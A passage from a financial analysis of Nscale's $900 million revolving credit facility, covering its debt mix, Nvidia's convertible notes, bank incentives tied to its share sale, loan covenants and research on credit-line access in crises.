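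Nscale can pay for the same things with cash from share sales, but it can spend that cash only once. After repaying the revolver, it can borrow the money again for another site. Borrowing for a few months also costs much less than permanently giving up part of the company, provided that Nscale can repay that quickly.

A data centre developer such as Nscale needs short-term money because it has to secure land and power, pay builders, order chips, and then install and test everything before a customer pays full rent. At Monarch, where the first phase is due by early 2028, well over a year could pass between the Anthropic agreement of August 2026 and the first rent.

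Most of Nscale's business is at this early stage. *Nscale’s debt hits $5.5bn as it leans harder on Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November the company had about $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, of which $6.4 billion, or 6%, were active. Most of its contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that customers owe the agreed payments whether or not they use the capacity. This makes future income more predictable but does not make it arrive sooner.

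The first-half accounts are consistent with the same gap. Rijo reports that Nscale's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its service, was $189.6 million before depreciation, while its revenue was $140.6 million. EconoTimes reports that GPU clusters in Portugal and Norway began operating during those six months. Costs may have exceeded revenue partly because some sites had opened but were not yet earning full rent, though high running costs would produce the same result.

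### A $500 million cluster

In a hypothetical example, Nscale orders a $500 million cluster and pays a $100 million deposit from the revolver. A term loan covers the other $400 million when the chips arrive. Nine months after the order, Nscale uses money from the customer to repay the $100 million it drew from the revolver.

| Month | Event | Owed on the revolver | Owed on the term loan |
|---|---|---|---|
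| 0 | Nscale orders the cluster and pays the deposit | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | The chips arrive and the term loan pays the balance | 100 | 400 |
| 9 | Customer money repays the deposit | 0 | 400 |

At the 6.5% interest rate assumed earlier, financing the $100 million deposit for nine months costs about $4.9 million (100 × 0.065 × 9/12), which is less than 1% of the price of the cluster.

If Nscale had instead sold $100 million of shares at the March valuation, its owners would have given up about 0.7% of the company. That stake would be worth about $204 million if Nscale later listed at $30 billion. The $4.9 million looks cheap by comparison, but the new shareholders would also have taken on part of the risk that the cluster failed.

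The weak point of the example is the repayment date. If the customer pays $15 million a month from month 6, and $5 million of this is left after running costs and term loan payments, Nscale would have only $15 million towards the deposit by month 9. The customer would have to pay the other $85 million in advance, which is plausible because it equals about 9% of the rent on a five-year contract. Without any advance payment, Nscale would need until month 26 to repay the deposit. The interest would rise to about $8.9 million, and part of the credit line would be tied up for more than two years.

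A late delivery would cost Nscale more in lost rent than in interest. Three extra months of interest on the deposit would cost $1.6 million, but Nscale would also wait three months longer for $45 million of rent. The revolver can keep a project going through such a delay but can't replace the missing income. If several sites run late together, Nscale could use up the limit just when it needs to pay new deposits.

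### How much of the funding is debt?

Nscale owed much less than the $9.5 billion total of the loans and notes in the funding table. Dina reports that its total debt was $78.9 million at the end of 2025. The debt rose to $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 and $5.5 billion on 30 September.

Press reports on the November filing do not break down the $5.5 billion. The next table uses the announced limits to show the most each source could have contributed by 30 September. It leaves out $1 billion of notes that Nvidia was due to buy in November.

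| Source | Most it could have contributed |
|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $2.36 billion |
| European GPU loan | $1.40 billion |
| Narvik loans | $0.79 billion |
| Ward County loan | $1.85 billion |
| Madison loan | $1.20 billion |
| Revolver | $0.90 billion |
| Total | $8.50 billion |

The convertible notes were probably the largest single part of the total. If Nscale counted them at face value, they made up $2.36 billion, or 43%, and loans made up about $3.16 billion. In that case, Nscale had borrowed 60% of what its other loans allowed if the revolver was undrawn, or 43% if it was fully drawn.

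The $5.5 billion debt total almost certainly includes the convertible notes, although companies sometimes report such notes separately. Without them, the whole total would have to be loans, and the five chip and site loans allow only $5.24 billion between them. Nscale would have had to draw all of that, including the full $3.05 billion of American loans that had closed only a month earlier, and borrow another $276 million elsewhere. That is hard to believe because the loans pay out in stages.

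It is less certain that the $3.16 billion came entirely from the announced loans. It could include equipment finance that Nscale never announced, or debts of companies it bought. Nscale may also carry the notes in its accounts above or below their face value. Most of the sum probably came from the chip and site loans, because they had by far the most available to borrow.

Nscale owed about $1.9 billion more than the $3.58 billion it held in cash. By then it could have paid the example's $100 million deposit from its own cash. If the listing goes ahead, the notes will convert into shares, removing $2.36 billion of the debt without any cash repayment.

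### Did Nvidia promise $1 billion or $2 billion?

Nscale's first filing disclosed $1 billion of convertible financing from Nvidia. According to Dina, Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia had committed $2 billion to the same financing. The two figures are consistent if Nvidia bought $1 billion of notes alongside the other investors in September and agreed to buy another $1 billion in November.

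The wording of the November filing supports this reading. According to EconoTimes, the filing describes a separate sale to Nvidia, due to close around 16 November, of "a further $1 billion" in unsecured convertible notes or non-voting shares. Stanciuc also lists Nvidia among the September investors and treats its later $1 billion as a separate commitment.

*AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the original plan to raise about $1.5 billion through notes led by Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. The final total was $3.36 billion, about $140 million less than planned. If Nvidia supplied $2 billion, the other investors supplied $1.36 billion and accounted for the whole shortfall.

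Nvidia therefore probably accounts for about 60% of the notes. It would have held about $1 billion of Nscale's debt on 30 September, and the second $1 billion would be in addition to the $5.5 billion if it arrived as notes. Nscale's largest source of new money in September was one of its chip suppliers, and Nscale is likely to spend some of the cash on Nvidia's chips.

### Who gets paid first if a project fails?

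A project's pledged assets go first to its own lenders. Any remainder goes to the project company's other creditors, such as builders and landlords, before the parent and its lenders receive anything.

Guarantees can change the order of repayment. If a project company guaranteed the revolver, the revolver's banks could claim directly against it, alongside its unsecured creditors. Project lenders usually try to prevent this. It is more common for the parent to guarantee a project, especially during construction, when it may promise to cover the project's debts or cost overruns. If the parent had guaranteed the project's debt in the earlier example, the lenders could pursue it for the $350 million still owed after the sale of the project's assets.

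Suppose the parent also fails, with $1 billion of assets. It owes $900 million on a fully drawn revolver and $3.36 billion on the convertible notes, which rank equally with other unsecured debt. The table shows who would receive the $1 billion, in millions of dollars.

| Terms | Revolver banks | Noteholders | Project lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revolver is secured on all the parent's assets | 900 | 100 | 0 |
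| The revolver is unsecured | 211 | 789 | 0 |
| The revolver is unsecured and the parent guaranteed the project loan | 195 | 729 | 76 |

The banks recover all their money with collateral and less than a quarter of it without. A listing would also improve their position, because the notes would become shares, which rank behind the banks' loans. The banks would then recover their $900 million in full even without collateral, leaving $100 million for shareholders.

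## Why would twelve banks lend to a young company that loses money?

The banks have not publicly given their reasons, so any explanation is partly inference. Nscale had signed contracts with a very large customer and had recently raised money from shareholders, both of which ordinarily attract lenders. It was also preparing to sell up to $3 billion of shares in New York, and banks earn much more from handling a share sale than from an unused credit line. To the extent that the share sale influenced the banks, their participation is weaker evidence of Nscale's ability to repay.

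### Contracts and shareholders' money

A bank that lends to a loss-making company needs some reason to expect income later, and Nscale's contracts are the obvious one. They were worth $38.0 billion at the end of 2025, according to Dina, and about $51 billion by early August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, so the July total was probably between the two. Anthropic did not sign until 26 August, The Next Web (2026) reported, so the banks could not have counted its money as contracted.

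The banks were relying mainly on Microsoft. Rijo puts the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts at up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion total at the end of August. Without Anthropic's $44.6 billion, Microsoft accounts for up to $43.8 billion of the remaining $58.8 billion, or about three quarters. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, so there is little doubt that it can pay. The larger risk is that Nscale delivers late or not at all, in which case Microsoft may owe nothing. By July the banks had some evidence that Nscale could deliver, because its quarterly revenue had just risen from about $37 million to more than $100 million.

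The contracts probably protect the revolver's banks less than they protect the lenders to individual projects. Nscale said its two American loans from August had received investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to debt they consider unlikely to default. Those ratings apply only to the loans, not to Nscale as a whole. The project lenders also have first claim on the pledged assets.

Shareholders' money helps protect the banks because lenders get paid first. Suppose a company has $3 billion of assets, paid for with $2.1 billion from shareholders and $900 million from a revolver. The assets could lose 70% of their value before the banks lost anything. Nscale's recent share sales had raised about $3.1 billion.

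But Nscale was using up this protection quickly. Its net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 equalled about a third of that $3.1 billion, although part of the loss may not have been cash. The banks therefore had reason to care whether Nscale could raise more. PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) cites an August Bloomberg report that the listing could come as soon as September and raise up to $3 billion. A $3 billion sale would bring in more than three times the revolver's limit. The banks probably had this money in mind when they lent, though none has said so.

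### What the loan earns for a bank

Sharing the loan limits what each bank can lose. If the twelve banks split it equally, each would commit $75 million, which is about half a day's profit for J.P. Morgan at its 2024 rate. The same loss would matter more to KeyBank, which is far smaller. The small share does not explain why a bank would want to lend in the first place.

The loan's own fees are a weak reason to lend. The table shows what a bank with a $75 million commitment might earn at the rates assumed earlier for the revolver (a 2.5% margin, a 0.4% commitment fee and a 1% upfront fee). It compares this with the fees for underwriting the share sale, in which banks market the shares and usually buy them from the company to resell to investors. Nscale's prospectus leaves those fees blank, so the table assumes that they total 3% of a $3 billion sale, or $90 million, with 60% going to three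 lead banks, 30% to ten other bookrunners (the banks that collect investors' orders) and 10% to nine co-managers, which have smaller roles.

| Source of income | Income for one bank |
|---|---|
| Commitment fee, if Nscale draws nothing | $0.3 million a year |
| Margin, if Nscale draws everything | $1.9 million a year |
| Upfront fee on the loan | $0.75 million, once |
| Share sale, as a lead bank | $18 million, once |
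| Share sale, as another bookrunner | $2.7 million, once |
| Share sale, as a co-manager | $1 million, once |

Suppose a bank had lent its full $75 million and would lose 60% of it, or $45 million, if Nscale defaulted. The yearly margin of $1.875 million would then cover the expected loss only if the chance of default was below about 4.2% a year (1.875 ÷ 45). Over the long run, roughly 3% of companies that S&P rates single-B, well below investment grade, have defaulted within a year. The margin on a loan to such a company would cover the expected losses but leave little for staff and capital.

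Banks often accept thin returns on revolvers because they hope to sell the borrower other services. On these assumptions, a lead role in the share sale would pay as much as 60 years of commitment fees, while a co-manager's role would pay little more than three years' worth. The prospect of underwriting fees was therefore a strong motive for only a few of the banks.

### The timetable of the share sale

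Nscale had begun preparing its listing well before the revolver closed. US rules let a company submit a draft registration statement confidentially, so the regulator can comment before the public sees it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting the offer to investors.

| Date in 2026 | Registration and share sale | Other work by the banks |
|---|---|---|
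| 3 February | Reuters reports that Nscale has hired Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan | |
| 17 February | Nscale submits its first confidential draft | |
| March | | Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan place the $2 billion share round; Morgan Stanley advises on the purchase of Monarch's owner |
| May and June | Nscale submits two amended drafts | |
| 7 July | | Twelve named banks provide the revolver |
| August | Nscale submits a third amended draft | J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arrange the two American loans |
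| 18 September | Nscale publishes its registration statement | |

Reuters' *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (2026) shows that Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan already had the job of handling the share sale five months before they lent. This rules out the simplest version of the theory that banks lent to win that job. Goldman Sachs had worked with Nscale even earlier, as the only placement agent (the bank that finds buyers for privately sold shares) for the $1.1 billion round of September 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in Largest Series B Funding Round*. In March 2026, Nscale named both banks as placement agents.

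Still, the two banks may have lent to keep a job they already had. Companies can change their underwriters or the split of the fees until shortly before a sale, so a lead bank that refused to join the client's revolver would have risked losing the job or part of its fees.

Morgan Stanley's position is less clear. Reuters did not mention the bank in February, but by September it was one of the three leads. Its part in the revolver may have helped, as may its earlier work on the Monarch purchase, which Nscale (2026) announced in March.

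More business followed the revolver. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the American loans eight weeks later, and Goldman Sachs worked on the convertible notes that Nscale sold in September. But these two banks had the closest ties to Nscale before July and might have won the work anyway.

### Which lenders are also selling the shares?

At least six of the twelve named lenders are also underwriting Nscale's share sale. Nscale (2026) announced the public filing on 18 September. Rijo counts 22 banks in the sale, made up of three lead bookrunners, ten other bookrunners and nine co-managers. 杨 also counts 22, including three leads. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) does not break down its count, so 22 is the better figure.

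| Lender | Reported role in the share sale | Other reported work on Nscale's deals |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Lead bookrunner | Share rounds of September 2025 and March 2026, American loans, convertible notes |
| J.P. Morgan | Lead bookrunner | Share round of March 2026, American loans |
| Morgan Stanley | Lead bookrunner | Advised Nscale on buying Monarch's owner |
| Bank of America | Bookrunner | – |
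| Mizuho | Bookrunner | An affiliate advised the sellers of Monarch's owner |
| RBC Capital Markets | Bookrunner | – |
| Crédit Agricole CIB, Deutsche Bank, KeyBank, MUFG, SMBC, TD Securities | None reported | – |

Rijo names seven of the 22 underwriters, and all but Cantor are also named lenders. The full overlap is probably larger than six, because several banks in the last row regularly underwrite American share sales and could be among the 15 underwriters Rijo does not name.

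Lending was probably not a condition for joining the share sale. Even if all twelve lenders are underwriters, at least ten of the 22 underwriters are not on Nscale's July list of lenders. But lending does seem to be linked to leading the sale, since the first three banks on the list are the sale's three leads.

Companies about to list often borrow from the banks that will handle their share sale. J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led both CoreWeave's 2024 revolving credit facility and its share sale five months later. Once Nscale had chosen the same three banks for its listing, they could be expected to join its lending syndicate too, so their participation is little additional evidence of Nscale's creditworthiness.

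### Does lending win underwriting work?

Critics of combining lending with underwriting worry that a bank will make a poor loan, or charge too little for it, to win more profitable underwriting work. The evidence that lending helps banks win this work is fairly good, but estimates of how much it helps differ.

In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (2006), Alexander Ljungqvist, Felicia Marston and William Wilhelm studied 16,625 American share and bond offerings sold between December 1993 and June 2002. They found that a company's choice of bank to lead an offering depended most on the strength of the bank's earlier underwriting and lending relationships with the company.

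Sreedhar Bharath and colleagues found a weaker effect in *So What Do I Get?* (2007). Banks that had already lent to a company were only slightly more likely to win its underwriting work, but they had a 42% chance of providing its next loan, against 3% for other banks. By this estimate, joining the revolver improved a bank's chances of lending to Nscale again much more than its chances of being hired to sell Nscale's shares.

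### Does it soften credit judgement?

Defenders of the practice reply that a bank that both lends to a company and sells its shares needs to investigate it only once, and may pass on some of the saving. Nscale fits this argument well. By July it had prepared three versions of its registration statement, so the lead banks had been examining its accounts and contracts for months.

Steven Drucker and Manju Puri tested the idea in *On the Benefits of Concurrent Lending and Underwriting* (2005). They examined more than 2,000 share sales by American companies between 1996 and 2001. They compared sales in which an underwriter also lent to the company within six months before or after the sale with sales by similar companies whose underwriters did not lend. Companies that used the same bank for both paid lower underwriting fees and lower loan margins, and those below investment grade benefited most.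 The banks also gained, because lending raised their chances of winning current and future business.

Nscale's revolver would meet the six-month test if the shares were sold by early January 2027. But Drucker and Puri studied share sales by companies that were already listed. Those companies had a market price and a record of published accounts, and Nscale has neither. A bank's private knowledge may be worth more in Nscale's case because outsiders know so little, but the bank also has less history to judge by.

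Carolina Schenone's *The Effect of Banking Relationships on the Firm's IPO Underpricing* (2004) is closer to Nscale's situation because it concerns first listings. Companies usually sell their first shares for less than the market will pay on the opening day, and this underpricing costs existing owners money. Schenone found that underpricing was about 17% lower for companies that already had a banking relationship with a prospective underwriter, which suggests that the relationship gave investors some reassurance.

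A cheap loan does not confirm the defence, since a bank may charge less because it has saved on research or because it wants to be hired for the share sale. Charles Calomiris and Thanavut Pornrojnangkool questioned whether the discount exists in *Relationship Banking and the Pricing of Financial Services* (2009). In their data, banks that combined lending and underwriting appeared to charge extra for both.

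Daniel Neuhann and Farzad Saidi studied the gradual removal of American limits on combining lending with securities business in *Do Universal Banks Finance Riskier but More Productive Firms?* (2018). Once banks could do both, they financed companies with 14% higher volatility, and those companies' productivity rose by 3%. Banks that offer both services seem to accept more risk, but the productivity gain suggests that they aren't lending carelessly. Nscale looks like a company that such banks would finance but a bank that only makes loans might refuse.

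Investors in the shares face a different danger, that a bank will sell them securities to get its own loan repaid. The best-known case is WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002. Investors accused banks of selling them the company's bonds in 2001 after privately downgrading its credit, and J.P. Morgan paid $2 billion in 2005 to settle their claims.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, treats an underwriter as having a conflict of interest if at least 5% of the net proceeds will repay its own loans. For a $3 billion sale, that threshold would be about $150 million. If the proceeds repaid a fully drawn revolver, a bank with an equal share would receive $75 million, or 2.5%, so a bank would need about twice that share to reach the threshold. Nscale plans to use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", according to Rijo, which could include repaying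 the revolver.

### The rule against tying

A 1970 amendment to the US Bank Holding Company Act bars a bank from making a loan, or offering a better rate, on condition that the customer also buys certain other services, such as underwriting, from the bank or its affiliates. Traditional banking products are exempt, so a bank may require a borrower to keep deposits with it.

The rule allows a bank to lend in the hope of winning underwriting work, and it allows a company to choose to reward its lenders with roles in a share sale. An overlap between lenders and underwriters is therefore lawful in itself, and there is no public evidence that any of Nscale's banks broke the rule.

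### How much do the banks' names tell us?

The more a bank stood to gain from other business with Nscale, the weaker its participation is as evidence that Nscale can repay. Suppose a bank would lose its role in the share sale if it refused to lend $75 million. If Nscale fails before listing, the bank loses $45 million of the loan and earns no underwriting fee. If Nscale lists, the bank earns the fee and gets its money back. Ignoring interest, a lead bank with an $18 million fee would break even at a 29% chance of failure (18 ÷ (18 + 45)). Another bookrunner would break even at about 6%, and a co-manager at about 2%, because their fees are smaller.

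No credit committee would knowingly accept odds close to 29%, and a lead bank would also damage its reputation if its client collapsed just before a listing. But the calculation shows why the participation of the most prestigious banks is not the best evidence of sound credit. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley probably knew Nscale better than the other lenders did, but they also had the most to gain from lending. The participation of the six lenders with no reported role in the share sale is stronger evidence, if they really had none, though even they may have lent in the hope of making more loans later.

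The list of lenders is reasonable evidence that well-informed banks thought Nscale would survive long enough to raise more money. But they could have lent without believing that Nscale could repay $900 million from its own income, so the list is only weak evidence that it can. The loan's margin and collateral would be better evidence.

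## Could the banks refuse the money when Nscale needs it?

The banks could refuse, but only on grounds that the credit agreement allows, such as Nscale having broken one of its promises. They cannot refuse because they have lost enthusiasm for AI or could earn more elsewhere. A company that builds data centres is most likely to break a promise when its sites run late, which is also when it most needs to borrow.

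Nscale did not announce the revolver's covenants in July, and press coverage of the prospectus has focused on the company's debts and losses. The covenants probably follow American practice, since a New York partner at Milbank led the work for the lenders.

### What a borrower confirms before each draw

A borrower normally repeats a set of factual statements each time it draws, such as that its accounts are accurate and that no undisclosed lawsuit threatens the business. Most of these statements need to be true only "in all material respects", so small errors in them don't matter.

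The vaguest of these statements is that the business has suffered no "material adverse change" since a given date. Some agreements require it only at closing and others at every draw. Requiring it at every draw gives the banks more room to refuse, because the loss of a large customer might count as such a change. Even so, banks seldom rely on this clause alone, because American courts interpret it narrowly and a bank that wrongly refuses to lend may have to pay damages.

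The borrower also confirms that it is not in default. American agreements usually distinguish a "default" from an "event of default", which is a default that has become serious enough for the lenders to act on. Suppose a company delivers its quarterly accounts late, and the agreement gives it 30 days to fix this. It is in default from the first day, so it cannot draw, but the banks cannot demand repayment until the 30 days are over.

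Some covenants, such as limits on other debt, apply all the time. Financial covenants, which set a minimum or maximum for a figure in the accounts, usually apply on fixed dates, often the last day of each quarter. Many revolvers for heavily indebted companies apply the financial test only if the borrower has drawn more than 35% or 40% of the limit. If Nscale's threshold were 40%, it could owe up to $360 million without facing the test. The other $540 million would be less dependable because drawing it would make the test apply.

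### What happens after a breach

The borrower usually knows about a breach first and has to tell the administrative agent promptly. After each quarter, a company officer also signs a certificate showing the covenant calculations. Once a covenant is broken, the banks can refuse new draws without a vote, but they need one to lend despite the breach.

Some agreements let shareholders repair a breach by putting in new money within two or three weeks. Otherwise the borrower asks the lenders for a waiver. If the twelve named banks had equal shares, seven would usually have to agree. Lenders often charge a fee for a waiver, and 0.25% of $900 million would be $2.25 million.

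Lenders more often ask for new terms than forgive a breach outright. *Resolving financial covenant defaults in revolving lines of credit*, a guide for borrowers by the law firm UB Greensfelder, describes several possible changes. The lenders may relax a ratio for the next few quarterly tests or replace it with a test of liquidity, meaning the money a company can get quickly. They may also count fewer of the borrower's assets when calculating how much it can borrow, which reduces the amount available even if the official limit stays the same.

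Loan agreements also commonly add two percentage points to the interest rate during an event of default, which would cost Nscale an extra $6 million a year on $300 million of drawn debt. Lenders may demand collateral or a smaller commitment in return for a waiver.

If talks fail, a majority of the lenders can cancel the undrawn commitment and demand immediate repayment of what Nscale has already borrowed. They have good reason to hesitate, because a half-built data centre is worth much less in a bankruptcy than a finished one with a paying customer. But the power to demand repayment gives them a strong position in the talks.

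A breach can also affect other loans through a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one loan count as a default on another. A cross-acceleration clause applies only if the lenders on the first loan have demanded early repayment. With cross-default, a company may have to negotiate with all its lenders at once over a problem that one group would have waived.

Nscale has separate groups of lenders for its chips, its sites and its convertible notes. If the revolver's cross-default clause covers the project companies, a default caused by late installation in Texas could block a draw meant for Norway. Borrowers try to exclude project companies from the clause, or to limit it to debts above a certain size. Nscale has not said what it negotiated.

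### Why profit tests suit Nscale badly

A common covenant limits a company's debt to a multiple of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). If the maximum is four times EBITDA, a company with $400 million of debt needs EBITDA of at least $100 million.

Nscale could not have met such a test in the first half of 2026. Rijo reports product and technology costs of $51.3 million. Those costs and the direct cost of Nscale's service together exceeded revenue by about $100 million, before any sales or administrative costs. Loan agreements often let borrowers leave out some expenses, such as share awards to staff, but Nscale would have had to leave out a great deal to show a profit.

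The test would also be a poor warning signal, because a company that builds exactly on schedule can look worse every quarter until its customers start paying. Its lenders need a test that distinguishes planned losses from trouble.

One alternative is to require a minimum amount of cash. A CoreWeave loan document on Boardroom Alpha, which republishes company filings, sets the minimum at $50 million until September 2025, $100 million from then until August 2027, $75 million for the following year, and $50 million after that.

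Another is a debt-service coverage ratio, which compares the cash a project earns after running costs with the interest and repayments it owes. Lenders can delay this test until the project is running. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports a minimum ratio of 1.35 on a CoreWeave loan from August 2026. That loan's test starts when the lenders' commitments end or at the end of 2026, whichever comes first. At that ratio, a project with $100 million of debt payments due must earn $135 million in cash after running costs, so that cash could fall by about a quarter and still cover the payments.

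Lenders can also tie borrowing to contracted revenue, the value of signed customer contracts. This suits Nscale better than a profit test, but how easily Nscale could pass depends on which contracts count, since few of its contracts are active yet. A test that counted every signed contract would be easy to pass until a large customer left, as Microsoft did at Loughton.

### An invented example of a cash covenant

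Suppose a company with an undrawn $900 million revolver has promised to hold at least $300 million of cash at the end of each month. It expects to have $350 million at the end of June. Then a site opens late, and a customer puts off a $100 million payment until July. The company will have $250 million, $50 million below the minimum.

Whether this is a breach depends on what counts under the covenant and what the company does before the end of the month. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

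| What the covenant counts | Action before the end of June | Amount counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | None | 250 | Breach |
| Cash only | The company draws 50 | 300 | Pass |
| Cash and undrawn credit | None | 1,150 | Pass |

If only cash counts, the company can draw $50 million in June, while it is still keeping its promises. At the rates assumed earlier, holding that money for three months would cost about $0.8 million more than leaving it undrawn. If the company waits until July, it loses access to the whole $900 million because it is $50 million short. The customer's payment may not restore access, because under many agreements such a breach lasts until the lenders waive it.

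Some lenders block early draws with an "anti-hoarding" clause, which stops a borrower from drawing while it holds more than a set amount of cash. A company with a covenant like this one would want any such limit to be well above $300 million.

Nscale was far from this position on 30 September, when it had $3.58 billion in cash, almost 12 times the minimum in the example, though a covenant might not count cash held in project companies. The risk will grow if Nscale spends the cash on construction before its customers begin to pay.

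### CoreWeave's covenant change

CoreWeave's lenders changed their covenants to fit a later building timetable. In November 2025, the company cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data centre. On 31 December, it amended a delayed draw term loan from July 2025, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026). The amendment lowered the minimum liquidity requirement to $100 million for certain months of 2026 and postponed the first test of debt-service coverage. Reuters says the changes brought the loan into line with CoreWeave's expected delivery schedules and reported results.

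Given the forecast and the amendment, construction delays were likely a main reason for the change. Reuters does not report that CoreWeave had broken a covenant. The company seems to have renegotiated before it could fail the original tests, which is much easier than asking for a waiver afterwards.

The case is encouraging for Nscale because lenders to an AI cloud company chose to wait for a late project. But their loan was a term loan to CoreWeave's subsidiaries rather than a revolver for the whole company. CoreWeave also had about $5 billion in annual revenue by then, and more experience than Nscale in delivering what it had sold.

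Delays can cause a different problem if a company has been too optimistic about them. *CoreWeave Hid Data Center Delays, Investors Say* (Price, 2026) reports that investors brought a proposed class action in January 2026 accusing CoreWeave of misleading them about its capacity and building delays. The allegations come from shareholders, not lenders, but a borrower that gave its banks a false account of its progress might also have made an untrue statement in a draw request, which would give the banks grounds to refuse the next one.

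### How often borrowers lose access

In the best-known study of the question, *Bank Lines of Credit in Corporate Finance* (2009), the economist Amir Sufi concluded that a credit line can substitute for cash only if a company keeps its cash flow high. Banks commonly set covenants based on cash flow and restrict access to the line when a borrower breaks them.

In the working version, Sufi (2006) chose 300 listed American companies at random and read their annual reports for 1996 to 2003, which yielded 1,913 yearly observations. After a company violated a covenant, its credit line and the unused part of that line each fell by 15% to 25%. A fall in cash flow predicted violations better than a fall in net worth or in market value relative to book value.

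A cut of 15% to 25% would take $135 million to $225 million from Nscale's line, leaving at least $675 million if the banks waived the breach and let Nscale draw again. The percentages are averages, and the violation may not have caused the whole cut, because a company in trouble might have lost part of its credit line at renewal anyway.

The banks' financial health also matters. Chodorow-Reich and Falato studied loans from the 2008–09 financial crisis, when borrowers broke a covenant on more than a third of the loans in their data. Weaker lenders were more likely to force a cut in the commitment after a violation, so two borrowers that had broken the same covenant could be treated differently because of their banks' losses.

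### The rushes to draw in 2008 and 2020

Both crises suggest that banks generally honour existing credit lines even when they are cutting back on new loans. *Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008* (Ivashina and Scharfstein, 2010) found that many companies drew on their lines at once after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Total business lending by American banks rose by about 6% in five weeks, which could have been mistaken for a sign of a healthy credit market.

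New loans to large American borrowers fell by 47% in the last quarter of 2008 compared with the quarter before, to 79% below their peak in the second quarter of 2007, according to a summary of the research by Ivashina (2010). Some of the fall must have come from companies that no longer wanted to borrow. But the banks' own difficulties were part of the cause, because Ivashina and Scharfstein found that banks with better access to deposits cut their lending less, while banks that shared more credit lines with Lehman cut it more.

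A bank may also be willing to lend but unable to, and no covenant can remove that risk. When Lehman failed, borrowers could not count on its share of their credit lines, and some drew from the remaining banks as a precaution. Nscale's syndicate is large enough to limit this risk.

The rush in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, was larger. Business loans at American banks grew by about $480 billion in three weeks, mostly because companies drew on existing credit lines. The banks could meet the demand partly because they had entered the crisis with plenty of capital, and partly because deposits and Federal Reserve support were flowing in.

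In *Bank Liquidity Provision across the Firm Size Distribution* (2022), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Olivier Darmouni, Stephan Luck and Matthew Plosser examined loan records that large banks report to the Federal Reserve and found that large companies accounted for almost all of the increase in lending. Small companies drew much less, although they needed money too. Their credit lines had shorter terms and more collateral, which gave the banks more discretion.

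*What explains the crash of bank stock prices during COVID 19* found that banks facing large draws during the rush then made fewer term loans. Banks whose customers drew much more than they deposited opened fewer new credit lines.

Nscale may need term loans to repay its revolver, so a shortage of them could be a serious problem. In a crisis, the banks might fund a $300 million draw for chips as promised, but Nscale might then be unable to get the term loan meant to replace it. A committed term loan would reduce this risk, though it would also have draw conditions.

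### Does this evidence apply to Nscale?

Nscale would not have qualified for Sufi's sample, which required at least four years of public accounts. It is also losing far more money relative to its sales than an established company normally could, so the 15% to 25% range is a poor forecast of what its banks would do. Nscale's covenants are unlikely to be based on current cash flow, since it would have broken such covenants almost immediately.

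Sufi's broader finding applies better here: a credit line is a poor substitute for cash when cash flow is low. The most likely cause of a breach is a late site. Nscale depends on utilities for power and on Nvidia for chips, and Nscale's prospectus warns that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority, according to Bloomberg, which Dina cites. A delay at either supplier could postpone customers' payments and bring Nscale closer to breaching a minimum-cash or contract covenant.

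The crisis studies are more reassuring about the banks' ability to pay. Nscale is closer in size to the large companies that drew freely on their credit lines in 2020 than to the small ones that did not, since it has billions of dollars in cash alone. But its lenders may have kept more discretion than they would with an established company of that size, because Nscale has a short record.

A slump confined to AI would put less strain on the banks than the crises of 2008 and 2020 did, so they should have the money to lend. But the Federal Reserve would have less reason to step in, and the banks would look especially closely at their AI borrowers. Nscale's access to the money would then depend mainly on whether it had kept its covenants and how willing its lenders were to change them.

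## How far does $900 million go against what Nscale has to build?

The credit line is small next to Nscale's commitments. The data centre it has promised Anthropic in West Virginia still needs at least $30 billion, and $900 million is at most 3% of that. At Nscale's apparent rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the whole line would have lasted about six weeks at most. It can cover gaps between larger payments, but Nscale will have to raise almost all the money for its building programme elsewhere.

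### What customers have ordered

Nscale reports two contract totals, one for active contracts only and one that also includes signed contracts that have not yet started. Dina gives both for the end of 2025 and for the November filing, and the middle row below is the difference between the two totals.

| Contracts | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | $0.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
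| Signed but not yet active | $37.5 billion | $99.4 billion |
| Total | $38.0 billion | $105.8 billion |

Active contracts grew almost thirteenfold in less than a year, so Nscale is delivering some of what it sells. But over the same period, the value of the work it had yet to deliver grew by about $62 billion, more than ten times the dollar increase in active contracts.

The largest contracts are worth up to $44.6 billion for Anthropic and up to $43.8 billion for Microsoft. The Anthropic sum covers four contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). The payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping the service available, and under one contract Anthropic must first accept the capacity. Late or unreliable service would therefore leave Nscale with less than the full $44.6 billion.

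About 25,000 GPUs were running at the end of August, or 5% of the 461,000 that Nscale had in use or under contract. Earlier that month, The Next Web had put the total at nearly 289,000, including 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Most of the roughly 172,000 GPUs added in the weeks between are probably for Anthropic, which signed during that time and accounts for most of the growth in contract value.

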